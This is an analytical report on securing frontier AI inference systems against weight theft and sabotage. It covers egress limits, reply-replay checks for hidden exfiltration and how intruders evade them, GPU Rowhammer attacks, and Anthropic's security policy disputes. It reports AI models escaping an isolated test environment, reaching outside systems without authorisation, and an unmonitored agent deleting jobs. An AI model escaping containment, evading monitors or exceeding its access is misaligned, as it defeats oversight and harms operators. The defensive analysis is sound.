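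Anthropic's use of three kinds of chip may also help a little, because exploits for memory errors often depend on the exact software they target. An exploit that works on a server with NVIDIA chips might fail on one with Amazon chips. But Anthropic also has to secure three sets of drivers and compilers.

### Reasons to expect similar flaws

Private systems contain publicly available software. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment that the company described as "highly isolated". The environment's only intended connection to the outside was a package server running Artifactory, a product many software companies use, and the models found a flaw in it that the vendor did not know about. They would have had this way out even if OpenAI's own code had been perfect. An image library or a driver in a serving stack could have a similar flaw.

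Labs are also under pressure to work quickly. After the intrusion, OpenAI said it was imposing strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity", which suggests it had accepted looser ones to save researchers' time. The teams that serve models are under pressure too, because accelerators are expensive and customers dislike waiting. Pickle is as convenient for a lab's engineers as for vLLM's, and a lab has far more machines to connect.

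Security practices at labs may also be less mature than outsiders assume. Thiergart, who estimated that most frontier labs were at SL2 to SL3, said in her May 2025 talk that some seemed to be well below that range and that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops. She based this on her dealings with the companies. Labs may have improved a lot since then.

Nobody outside a lab would normally hear about a flaw in its private code. CVE identifiers exist mainly so that users know what to update. If a lab runs the only copy of a program, it can fix a flaw quietly. The bug that showed ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations in 2023 did get an identifier, CVE-2023-28858, because it was in an open-source library. The same mistake in OpenAI's own code probably would not have received one. The lack of CVEs for Claude's inference engine is therefore almost no evidence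 of how secure it is.

Of the published flaws, those in media decoders are the most likely to apply to a frontier lab, because customers can reach these decoders and few companies write their own. Open management ports are common among small operators, but a frontier lab would have to be quite careless to have one.

### Whether secrecy still helps

An attacker can study vLLM's source code but can't download Anthropic's. This used to be a considerable obstacle, because finding a flaw in an unfamiliar system without its source code took skill and patience. Most of the AI bug-hunting described earlier, including the searches of FFmpeg, relied on source code.

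OpenAI concluded from the July intrusion that advanced models can find and exploit new attack paths in real systems "without source-code access". Its models had done so in its own research environment and at Hugging Face. During OpenAI's review of the intrusion, its models found further flaws in Artifactory.

This is good evidence that hiding the source code doesn't make a system safe. But OpenAI's models had advantages that an outsider attacking a lab would lack. They started inside the network, could send requests directly to the package server, and used what OpenAI called a substantial amount of computing power. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that would normally have stopped them. Artifactory is a commercial product, so other attackers could get a copy to practise on, and Hugging Face publishes much of its software. By contrast, a customer of Claude sees only the gateway and the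 replies. Nobody has publicly shown that an AI system can work out the structure of a lab's private engine from those and find a way in.

An experiment at Anthropic comes somewhat closer. The company built an automated system to get past the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons, and compared it with people competing for cash rewards. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic says the system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. The system took one or two days, while the human contests took weeks or months. The filters are private, and an attacker can test them with ordinary requests. However, getting past a filter differs from taking over a server, and Anthropic's system ran no risk of being banned.

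According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Claude models also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems in three incidents, after a mistake in setting up a test connected the models to the internet. These incidents are weaker evidence about secrecy, because an intruder can get in without a new flaw, for example by guessing a password.

The labs expect their models to get better at hacking. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking ability. In OpenAI's framework, a model with this ability could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Anthropic had held back Claude Mythos 5 for similar reasons, according to the security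 blog rud.is (2026).

However, new exploits may not be the main way AI helps attackers. In its September 2026 report on misuse of its models, Anthropic says AI adds more risk by helping throughout an attack than by producing exploits in bulk. An attacker with a stolen password could use a model to explore a lab's network quickly, and secrecy would slow that attacker down less.

Secrecy gives the labs a head start. They can use their strongest models to search their private source code for vulnerabilities before anyone else has access to those models. How much this helps depends on whether they do the search and fix what they find. It helps much less with parts that outsiders can obtain, and a source code leak could suddenly end the advantage.

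### Which attackers Anthropic plans for

This section does not cover the security frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or the Chinese labs. Anthropic's framework is unusually specific about attackers, and people have argued about it in detail.

In May 2025, Anthropic began protecting its newest model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards in its Responsible Scaling Policy. RAND's similarly named SL3 should withstand an employee who has access, but ASL-3 covers what Anthropic calls basic insiders, who have no access to systems that process the weights and can't request it. ASL-3 excludes insiders who have such access or can request it, states that target Anthropic specifically, and about ten other groups with comparable resources that could use zero-days in new kinds of attack.

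Anthropic added part of the insider exclusion on 14 May, about a week before it announced that ASL-3 was in force. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it made the exclusion because the main danger at that stage was that an unguarded model might help many people with weapons. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the model's filters than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. This reasoning makes some sense for an employee acting alone. But a criminal can also take over an employee's computer and use that person's access, as one commenter on LessWrong pointed out, and Anthropic says it does protect against criminals.

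Anthropic said it had considered attacks on internet-facing servers and on the interfaces used to host models, but most of the controls it described deal with other routes. For example, an employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. This would stop someone with a stolen password, but it would do less against an attacker who controls an inference server, because the server has to read the weights to run the model.

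Outsiders have checked parts of Anthropic's security. Auditors reviewed its early design for ASL-3 and suggested important improvements, and the company holds several standard security certifications. These are useful, but a certificate mostly shows that a company follows recognised procedures, not how far an intruder could get. Anthropic did not name the auditors or publish their findings. It also said it still had to reduce exceptions to its own controls, a problem that most large companies have but few mention in public.

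Anthropic's newer risk reports give outsiders more to examine, though not much about servers. The February 2026 report has over 100 pages, about two of which cover the security of the weights. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed a different part of the report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that its after-the-fact monitoring did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters, which rud.is describes as a real gap. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission, can demand an outside review. It had not asked for one of the August report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

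### The argument over Anthropic's cloud hosts

In November 2025, on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. The version then in force listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers that Anthropic should be "highly protected" against. Habryka reasoned as follows:

1. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold Claude's weights in many ordinary data centres. He inferred this from the number of regions where each company sells access to Claude.
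2. These companies build competing models, so they have a motive to steal the weights.
3. A senior executive who wanted the weights could give a team unlimited physical access to the machines and have the access logs altered.
4. A competent team with that access could read the weights from a running server. Anthropic and Pattern Labs had themselves published a design for preventing this, and most data centres did not yet follow it.

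Habryka thought a theft was unlikely. He estimated about a 6% chance that, in the following year, any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk. He didn't consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless, but he objected that the company, as far as he could tell, was not keeping its written commitment.

Two Anthropic employees gave different answers. Jason Clinton, the deputy head of security, wrote that ASL-3 protections applied to every environment where Anthropic deployed its models, including cloud platforms, with no exceptions. He would not discuss particular partners, but according to Anthropic's 2025 report, partners must have equivalent controls, including protection against their own insiders, records of access, and approval before anyone gets access. Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy, replied that the attack Habryka described was out of scope because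 Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders that May.

Habryka and Karnofsky then argued about who counts as an insider. The policy defined a sophisticated insider by access to "systems that process model weights". Habryka thought that if this included cloud companies' staff, it would exempt Anthropic from protecting against 2,000 to 3,000 people, when he and others had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky said he had understood the phrase to mean people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and didn't know why the policy was worded differently. But on that narrower reading, most data-centre managers are not insiders, so Anthropic would have to be protected against them. Karnofsky guessed that they would find it quite difficult to get the weights out, though he was not confident.

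Another commenter defended the cloud companies by citing Amazon's Nitro system, which runs its cloud servers and gives staff no way to read customers' data. The security firm NCC Group examined the design and found no gaps in that claim. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of defeating such protections. The evidence that Nitro protects against a dishonest technician is fairly strong. It is weaker for the attack Habryka had in mind, because Amazon designs Nitro and an executive could, in principle, order a change to it.

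Habryka's reading of the policy was better. Few people would call a rival company's executive an Anthropic insider, and Karnofsky's own definition excluded most such executives. It is harder to say whether the weights were in danger, because Habryka had not seen the machines or the contracts, and Clinton would not describe them. An executive who ordered such a theft would also risk going to prison and losing the company's cloud business.

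Nobody settled the question, because Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic still commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. But the policy no longer sets fixed lists of controls for future models, which Anthropic considered too rigid, and it no longer lists the attackers the company must withstand. Anthropic says it hopes and expects to remain highly protected against most attackers but can't guarantee this.

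The stronger standard is now a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic thinks that models able to replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons, or to automate AI research, would probably need security close to RAND's SL4. It says it can't commit to this alone because a careful company that stopped to improve its security might be overtaken by careless ones. For models that automate AI research, the recommendation also lets companies in a common safety regime stop treating one another as threats to their weights. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined such a regime, the recommendation would no longer cover the attack Habryka described.

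Anthropic also changed when the recommendation applies. The biological threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" an attacker, but since May 2026 it has covered models that can "functionally substitute" for experts. The Next Web points out that Anthropic believes its models may already give significant help but don't meet the new threshold.

Anthropic's practical plans have become more ambitious in some respects. In May, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals*. By October, it had built prototypes of such networks to see how much they would slow its staff, and it said it would put some inference systems in isolated environments in the near future. It also set new goals for the physical security of its data centres. It has not said which models the isolated systems will run or whether they will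 serve ordinary customers.

### What labs would have to disclose

Labs could settle much of this without publishing a map of their networks. An independent security firm could examine the systems in private and publish answers to a few questions:

- Can the program that opens customers' files read the weights, or reach a machine that can?
- Which parts of the serving stack come from public projects, and how long does the lab take to install a critical fix?
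- How far did testers get when they started with an ordinary customer account, and how far when the lab gave them control of one server? How long did staff take to notice?
- Who at each cloud company can log in to the machines or physically open them, and what would stop those people from reading the weights in memory?
- How many serious flaws did the lab find in its own serving code last year, and of what kinds?

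The answers to the last question would be as hard to interpret as CVE counts, since a lab that reported no flaws might not have looked for any. Realistic attack tests would be more informative, especially if the testers chose the targets.

Anthropic already has a procedure that could produce some of this. Its policy provides for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company, who read an almost complete risk report and publish their criticisms. But the policy requires a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the public report leaves out important information. A review that the Trust asks for can stay private. The policy also asks for reviewers with experience testing models for dangerous abilities, who may know little about securing servers, so Anthropic would need to add reviewers with that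 expertise.

Outsiders would also need to hear about thefts. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a lab could have its weights stolen without having to report it under that provision. In a policy proposal published in June, Anthropic recommended that any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights or malicious change to them should count as an incident, whether or not anyone had been harmed.

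## Whether control of a server yields a copy of the weights

An intruder who can run code on an inference server hasn't yet stolen the model. A theft has four conditions:

1. The intruder runs code on a machine that can reach the weights.
2. That code has permission to read them.
3. The intruder collects every part of the model.
4. The copy leaves the lab's network before anyone stops it.

The public evidence is good only for the first condition. NEAR AI lost control of an inference server in November, and researchers have found flaws in several popular engines that could have the same result. Nobody has publicly shown an outsider meeting the other three conditions at a frontier lab.

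### Reading the weights and collecting all of them

An intruder who controls a worker already has permission to read its part of the weights, but one who controls the gateway or the image decoder may lack that permission if the operator has restricted those programs' accounts.

In August 2026, Anthropic said it had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights, and had made its internal services verify one another's identity before communicating. Both changes should make it harder for an attacker to get from an unimportant server to the weights, but Anthropic gave no figures. The office of US congressman Greg Casar complained in a letter to Anthropic that the company had not fully answered which internal systems a compromised model could reach.

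Each worker holds only a share of a large model, and a copy missing even one share would probably be close to useless, because the model's calculations are spread over all the accelerators. But anyone who can read all of the storage behind the workers meets the second and third conditions at once. A lab could let each worker read only its own share, or cut off access to the storage once the model has loaded, though servers would need that access again after a restart.

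The nearest public case is OpenAI's July incident. OpenAI reported no theft of weights, but an intruder with the administrator access and credentials that its models obtained might have been fairly close to stealing them.

### How file size slows a thief

In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt proposed that a developer limit the total amount of data its inference servers can upload. Because the weights are large, a thief would then need a long time to get them out.

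The limit works best outside the server, where an intruder can't change it. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, give the example of an accelerator whose only outgoing connection carries at most 100 gigabytes a day, so even someone with full control of the accelerator can't send more than that.

The transfer time is the size of the weights in bits divided by the connection speed in bits per second. The size in bits is the number of parameters times the bytes used for each one, times eight. A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Transferring it takes 8,000 seconds (about 2.2 hours) at 1 gigabit per second, 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second, and 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

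| Parameters | Bytes per parameter | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405 billion | 2 | 0.81 TB | 1.8 hours | 7.5 days | 75 days |
| 1 trillion | 0.5 | 0.5 TB | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days | 46 days |
| 1 trillion | 1 | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 93 days |
| 1 trillion | 2 | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 19 days | 185 days |
| 3 trillion | 1 | 3 TB | 6.7 hours | 28 days | 278 days |
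| 6 trillion | 1 | 6 TB | 13 hours | 56 days | 556 days |

Companies can save memory by storing each parameter in fewer bytes, at lower numerical precision. This also makes the model quicker to steal. Labs rarely publish their models' sizes. A commenter on the post by Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues cites Elon Musk as saying that Grok-3 and Grok-4 have 3 trillion parameters and that Grok-5 will have 6 trillion. Anthropic has described its own weights only as "multi-terabyte".

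However, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that weights can be compressed below their stored size. Compression shortens all the times in the table proportionally, so a defender needs a generous margin.

File size also doesn't protect small secrets. A company may customise a public model with an adapter, a small set of extra weights. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues put a typical adapter at 10 to 200 megabytes. Even at 1 megabit per second, sending out a 100-megabyte adapter would take about 13 minutes.

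### What Anthropic has reported about its limits

Anthropic introduced its egress limits in May 2025 and called them more experimental than the rest of its new measures, many of which followed established practice. It also saw the limits as a step towards keeping the weights on networks with no outside connection, which it thought might eventually be necessary.

In a February 2026 report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might carry out sabotage, Anthropic said the limits made large thefts "more time-consuming and detectable". This is easier to believe than a claim that the limits prevent theft, because it is more modest.

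Anthropic then began a company-wide security effort in April, for which it reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. As part of it, the company set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Staff have to permit each kind of outgoing connection, which should leave fewer connections to limit and monitor.

Anthropic's August risk report still listed egress limits among ten controls that protect the weights. But according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* on rud.is, the company redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which, so outsiders can't tell whether the egress limits have important exceptions. The company also expects its weights to become harder to protect, partly because it is adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies.

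None of these documents gives the limit, the spare capacity it allows, or the number of transfers Anthropic has blocked. Without the limit, nobody outside the company can tell which column of the table is closest to Anthropic's situation.

### Customers' replies set a floor under the limit

A lab can't set its limit on outgoing data below the amount it has to send to customers. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues estimate that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size. On these figures, a limit just high enough for the replies would delay a thief by only about a day.

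One terabyte a day is an average of about 93 megabits per second. A limit of 1 megabit per second would allow only about 11 gigabytes a day, which might be enough for a small internal service but not for a popular chatbot.

The estimate is rough, and its footnote contains an error. The footnote starts from a trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and converts them to 500 gigabytes at two bytes per token. The correct result is 2 terabytes, which would put OpenAI at about 4 terabytes a day. That figure relies on the footnote's assumption that half of all tokens are output. If the share is a tenth, as the commenter estimates, OpenAI's total falls back to about 0.8 terabytes a day.

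The same commenter suggests that a data centre sends out 1 to 10 terabytes of text a day and that a frontier model takes up 1 to 10 terabytes. At those figures, a thief who used all of that capacity would need between about two and a half hours and ten days to copy the model out.

This is a worst case, because the thief would leave no capacity for replies to customers. As another commenter suggests, someone would notice if every request failed for 24 hours. A thief who used a tenth of the capacity would need ten times as long. But a lab has to set the limit above its average traffic to cope with busy periods, so the real limit would be looser than these averages suggest.

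### Compressing the replies

Greenblatt proposed compressing text before it crosses the limited connection and expanding it on the other side. Text compresses much more than weights do, so the lab could serve the same customers under a tighter limit.

Compression software such as gzip reduces Wikipedia text to about a third of its size. A language model can do better because it predicts the next word well, and predictable text takes little space to record. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues tested this on two large collections of real chatbot conversations. A small public model, Mistral-7B, reduced the text to 18% of its size. Adapters trained on particular subjects brought this down to 9%, or about 10% when the software had to choose the adapter from the customer's prompt alone. For their example of a one-terabyte model and a terabyte of replies a day, this compression extends the worst case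 from one day to about ten.

These methods reproduce the reply exactly. If the customer needs only the information in the reply, the model can also rewrite its answer as briefly as possible before the software compresses it. On mathematics and coding problems, this reduced the replies to about 3% of their original size. The reported figure is about 20 days, though a reduction to 3% would by itself give about 33.

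They also tried a more extreme method, in which a small model outside the protected area drafts an answer and asks the large model ten yes-or-no questions about it. Only the ten answers cross the limited connection. With Claude Haiku asking and Claude Opus answering, this closed 23–72% of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7–38% on harder ones. If it worked every time, it would extend the worst case to 250 days. The researchers say it isn't ready for production because it fails on many problems. On the easier tests, Haiku did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, which means much of the benefit came from Haiku checking its own work.

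Exact compression is the most useful of these ideas today because customers receive the reply unchanged. The results come from public conversations and benchmarks, so a lab's own traffic may compress less well. A lab would also have to run another model over every reply, and the savings apply only to text.

### Checking that replies match the model

A limit on how much data leaves the server does not restrict what the data contains, so an intruder who controlled the server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes detecting this by rerunning some requests on a separate, trusted machine.

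The check is possible because a model's random choices can be repeated. The software chooses each token using random numbers generated from a starting number called a seed. If the lab records the prompt, reply and seed, the trusted machine should reproduce the reply almost exactly. The machine can check all the tokens of a finished reply at once, which uses the hardware about three to five times more efficiently than writing the reply did.

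The match is not perfect, because accelerators round numbers slightly differently depending on how many requests they are handling. In the experiments, this left the choice of token uncertain in about 2% of cases. An intruder could exploit that uncertainty to get information past the check. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a public model with 30 billion parameters, the researchers calculated that an intruder could get out less than 0.5% of what the replies could otherwise carry. At that rate, stealing the one-terabyte model in their example would take over 200 days instead of about one.

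That result assumes that the trusted machine and the logs are secure, that the intruder cannot predict which replies the lab will check, and that the replies are the only way to get the weights out. The researchers tested public models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another, a large difference for a service that produces billions of tokens.

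A follow-up, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), found that false alarms were a serious problem. Between 41% and 87% of honest replies, depending on the model, contained at least one mismatch. The earlier paper had left open how to combine evidence from many replies. An alarm that triggered at the first token the earlier method classed as dangerous flagged nearly every honest stream of replies, and it missed every attack by an intruder who didn't know the seeds.

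Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead add up weak evidence over many replies. Their method keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, as long as honest traffic still resembles the traffic used to set it up. They tested it on four models with 1,000 simulated streams of 250 replies for each attack. It detected the intruder who lacked the seeds every time, typically within 6 to 14 replies, and raised no false alarms.

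An intruder who knew the seeds was much harder to catch. On Qwen3-32B, the method detected the two faster leak rates in every stream, but the slowest in only 5.6% of streams. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model behind the earlier paper's main result, the method detected none of the three rates within 250 replies.

The fastest of those undetected leaks carried about 0.03 bits per token. If a lab sends out a terabyte of text a day at two bytes per token, even an intruder who controlled every server could leak only about 1.9 gigabytes a day at that rate. Stealing a terabyte of weights would take nearly a year and a half, by which time the lab would probably have released a better model. The researchers acknowledge that such a leak could still carry small secrets.

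Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote both of these papers and the work on compression. By October 2026, Anthropic had built a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, which revealed one rare, harmless fault. Anthropic originally wanted the prototype to detect attackers who had modified a model. It might also help against theft, but Anthropic has not published how many replies the prototype checks or how small a leak it could detect.

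A lab that checks replies still benefits from limiting egress. An intruder who doesn't mind being discovered can ignore the check and send data as fast as the limit allows, so the limit determines how much gets out before someone acts. The limit also provides some protection if the check fails.

### Where these defences can fail

A limit on outbound data has to cover every exit and apply to the total. Ten thousand servers, each limited to 1 megabit per second, could together send a terabyte in about 13 minutes. Labs also have to send new weights to the data centres that run them, so at least one route must be allowed to carry terabytes, and that route needs its own approval and monitoring. When another company owns the data centre, the lab also depends on that company's controls, as Habryka argued.

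Slowing a thief also helps only if somebody uses the extra time. After OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged its agents in June, the company took 23 days to connect the agents with the Hugging Face intrusion. In that time, a thief could have taken two one-terabyte models at 10 megabits per second, or about a quarter of one at 1 megabit per second.

Anthropic's record is also mixed. In April, contractors at its data-labelling suppliers used a stolen API key to reach Claude Mythos Preview and other models, according to rud.is. The key let them use the models but did not give them the weights. Mythos Preview was reachable for about two weeks, though Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it. In another incident, an unmonitored AI agent deleted a large number of jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Staff found out only because the jobs were gone, a sign that copying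 weights would not have left.

A stolen credential may be the most serious weakness. It is so small that an egress limit can't stop it from leaving, and an output check might miss it. If it works from outside the lab, the thief may be able to download the weights from storage over a connection that the limit on the inference servers doesn't cover.

Labs can make stolen credentials much less useful. According to its February report, Anthropic rejects operations on sensitive resources when the request comes from outside approved networks, even if the credentials are valid. It also requires a new login every hour for privileged cloud accounts and blocks staff and software from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter. These controls don't depend on the model's size, so they should still help if thieves get better at shrinking the weights.

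## Sabotage through the serving stack

Sabotage of a served model takes four main forms:

- stopping the service, by crashing a server or making it too slow to use
- corrupting answers, so that the model seems to work but gives wrong, worse or altered replies
- mixing users' data, so that one customer's request affects or reveals another's
- altering the weights in memory, which changes the numbers the accelerators compute with but leaves the stored file intact

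Altering the weights is mainly a way of corrupting answers, but it can affect every customer of a server and calls for different checks.

Egress limits do almost nothing against these kinds of sabotage. A crash sends nothing out, and a corrupted answer is about the same size as a correct one and leaves by the same route. The size of the weights doesn't help the defender either, because flipping one of the eight trillion bits in a one-terabyte model can be enough to do damage, depending on which bit it is.

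Sabotage is also a risk for companies whose weights are public. Someone in the NEAR AI intruder's position could probably have changed the responses customers got from the company's open models.

### Valid requests that harm other customers

Some sabotage doesn't require breaking into the server. Zhao and colleagues built GRIEF, a fuzzer that tests inference servers with timed schedules of valid requests. Each schedule sets when the requests arrive, how long they are and whether the customer cancels them. GRIEF keeps changing the schedule and checks for crashes, delays and odd cache behaviour. It then replays suspicious schedules to rule out chance.

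The researchers ran it on vLLM and SGLang for eight hours each. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities, of which 10 have been confirmed by developers and two have CVE identifiers. But the paper's breakdown adds up to only 13: seven that corrupt data or break the separation between requests, four that cause delays, and two that crash or hang the server. The breakdown of the 10 confirmed cases adds up correctly and includes all seven in the first group.

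One of these seven, CVE-2026-7141, made the engine reuse out-of-date cached data from another request. To measure the effect, the researchers gave an 8-billion-parameter model school maths problems ten times under each of three conditions: alone, alongside a normal request, and alongside a request that triggered the flaw. The answers were stable in the first two conditions, but some changed in the third. In one problem, a mother receives 24, 48 and 15 baby outfits. The model normally gave the correct total of 87, but under attack it left out the first 24 and answered 63. The reply was fluent and the server reported no error.

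The attacker had little control over the result. When the researchers replaced the triggering request's text with unrelated text, each affected customer got exactly the same wrong answer as before. This flaw could make a service less reliable, but the experiment doesn't show that an attacker could choose the model's output or read another customer's text.

Another of the paper's examples is less convincing. The model worked out the correct answer, 20, and then rechecked it repeatedly until the reply was cut off. The scoring program took the last number in the text, 40, as the answer. A person reading the reply would have seen the right answer several times.

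The worst delay came from a single attacker who had only one request running at a time. The attack raised eight other clients' median wait for the first word of a reply from 12.1 milliseconds to 18.8 seconds. The researchers describe this as a 1,361-fold increase, though the ratio of their medians is about 1,550. These figures understate the delay because they cover only the 16 requests that received any reply in 47 minutes. Service returned to normal when the attack stopped.

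The attacker's request created extra work for the loop that drives the whole engine. The operating system kept pausing that loop, so everyone had to wait. An operator would need to limit how much work a single request can create, or keep customers on separate servers. Limiting how many requests a customer can run at once would not have helped, because the attacker ran only one.

GRIEF also found a crash in SGLang within about two minutes. The server was handling requests for several adapters, and its scheduler's record of which ones were loaded became incorrect. It came some time after the requests that caused it, so the log showed mostly successful replies just before the crash.

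Apart from the maths experiment, the tests ran a model with only half a billion parameters on a fast NVIDIA H100, which the researchers argue rules out an overloaded server as the cause. But the H100 finishes each step of such a small model very quickly, so the engine's other work takes up an unusually large share of the time. The delay might be much smaller with a frontier model. The cache flaw probably depends less on model size, because the mistake is in how the engine tracks requests.

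### Flipping bits in accelerator memory

Memory chips store bits as small electrical charges arranged in rows. If a program accesses one row often enough in a short time, neighbouring rows can lose charge, which can flip some of their bits. This effect, known as Rowhammer, lets a program change data it has no permission to write. Researchers have studied it in ordinary computer memory for over a decade.

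*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to demonstrate Rowhammer on a discrete GPU. It reported eight bit flips on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card. A single flip reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, an image-recognition model, from 80% to less than 1%.

The damage depended on which bit flipped. The researchers tested four flips on five image models. Two of the flips changed the most significant bit of a weight's exponent, which multiplies a typical weight by 65,536 in the 16-bit format they used. The other two flips hardly affected accuracy. The reported figures are the worst of 50 attempts per model, though eight attempts were usually enough.

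The attacker had to run their own program on the same GPU as the victim, and the card's error correction had to be off. A customer who sends prompts to a frontier lab can't normally run programs on its accelerators. An intruder who already controls a worker doesn't need Rowhammer, because they can overwrite the worker's weights directly. The attack is therefore most relevant where strangers share a GPU, as they do on some cloud services, or where an intruder can run a program on the GPU but can't change the model directly.

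A model that gets almost everything wrong would also attract attention quickly, so a saboteur might prefer a change that leaves it working normally on most tasks. *GPUBreach* (2026), by Lin, Yan and colleagues, cites earlier research in which bit flips removed a language model's safeguards.

The *GPUBreach* researchers used bit flips to gain access to all of the GPU's memory. They then changed one instruction in an NVIDIA math library stored there, which reduced the accuracy of models from as much as 80% to zero. The weights stayed intact, so checking only the weights would not have revealed the sabotage. The researchers also read a language model's weights from the GPU's memory and took control of the host machine, so this kind of flaw could help a thief too.

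In July 2025, NVIDIA advised switching on error correction, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. Error correction stopped both attacks, but it slowed machine-learning programs on the A6000 by 3–10% and used about 6% of the memory. *GPUBreach* found two cloud companies that left error correction off by default on cards of this type.

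Error correction no longer fully protects some cards against bit flips. It can repair one flipped bit in a small block of data and detect two, but it can mistake a block with three for valid data. With error correction off, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced up to about 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with about 16 for the original attack. With error correction on, it crashed an A6000 about once an hour on average and also gave the researchers control of the host machine. They needed several days to find suitable bits on that particular card.

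The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that NVIDIA issued a notice on 21 August and that the researchers planned to release their code on 15 November. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, summarised NVIDIA's advice for the people who run its machines. They should keep error correction on, restrict which parts of the host's memory the GPU can reach, watch for unusual memory errors and resets, and review who shares each GPU. The flaw is in the hardware, so a new driver alone doesn't fix it.

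GPUThor worked on four workstation cards: the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. The researchers found no bit flips on the newer cards they tried, or on the A30, which uses high-bandwidth memory. The largest data-centre accelerators also use high-bandwidth memory, so nobody seems to have shown the attack on the hardware a frontier lab is most likely to use. This is fairly reassuring for now, but not something to rely on too heavily. Researchers have used laboratory equipment to produce Rowhammer flips in an older generation of high-bandwidth memory, and GPUThor succeeded on cards that error correction had protected a year earlier.

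### How long accidental faults went unnoticed

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. The complaints looked like normal variation at first, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), but Anthropic traced them to three bugs. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the worst hour. Another put odd characters or broken code into replies. The third, the bug in the compiler for Google's chips, made the system choose worse responses more often than it should have.

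The quality of Anthropic's model outputs began to fall in early August. Anthropic announced that it had identified the causes on 12 September and closed the incident five days later, according to its *Model output quality* (2025). The Decoder reports that Anthropic admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long. The symptoms differed between models and hardware platforms, which made the problems harder to diagnose.

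Customers couldn't tell whether they were seeing a bug, deliberate cost-cutting or an attack. Anthropic felt it had to deny cost-cutting, saying, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Something similar happened the following spring with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the company could immediately confirm that the inference layer was unaffected, which is an improvement on 2025 if the confirmation was reliable. But according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), users still complained for six weeks before Anthropic had fixed the cause, three overlapping changes to the product.

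These episodes are good evidence that a lab can serve degraded answers for weeks without understanding why. They are a less reliable guide to deliberate tampering. The 2025 bugs affected many people, who complained. A saboteur could target only one company's requests or one subject, and could stop when staff began to investigate. The saboteur might also alter the logs that staff would use to find the cause.

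Tampering could be easier to find in other ways. Anthropic's staff had to separate three overlapping faults that came from software the company had chosen to run. An intruder's change would normally make a server differ from its approved version, which a lab can check for automatically. A saboteur who wanted to slow a rival's research noticeably would also have to reduce quality noticeably, which makes complaints more likely.

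### Which checks would detect which faults

The table compares attestation with three other checks a lab could use. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes if even one bit of the data changes. Test prompts are questions whose normal answers the lab already knows. Replay means rerunning customers' requests on a trusted machine, as in the schemes for detecting theft.

| Fault | Hash of loaded weights | Test prompts | Replay on a clean machine | Attestation |
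|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights altered in memory | Yes, if repeated after loading | If many answers change | Yes, if the checked reply changes | No |
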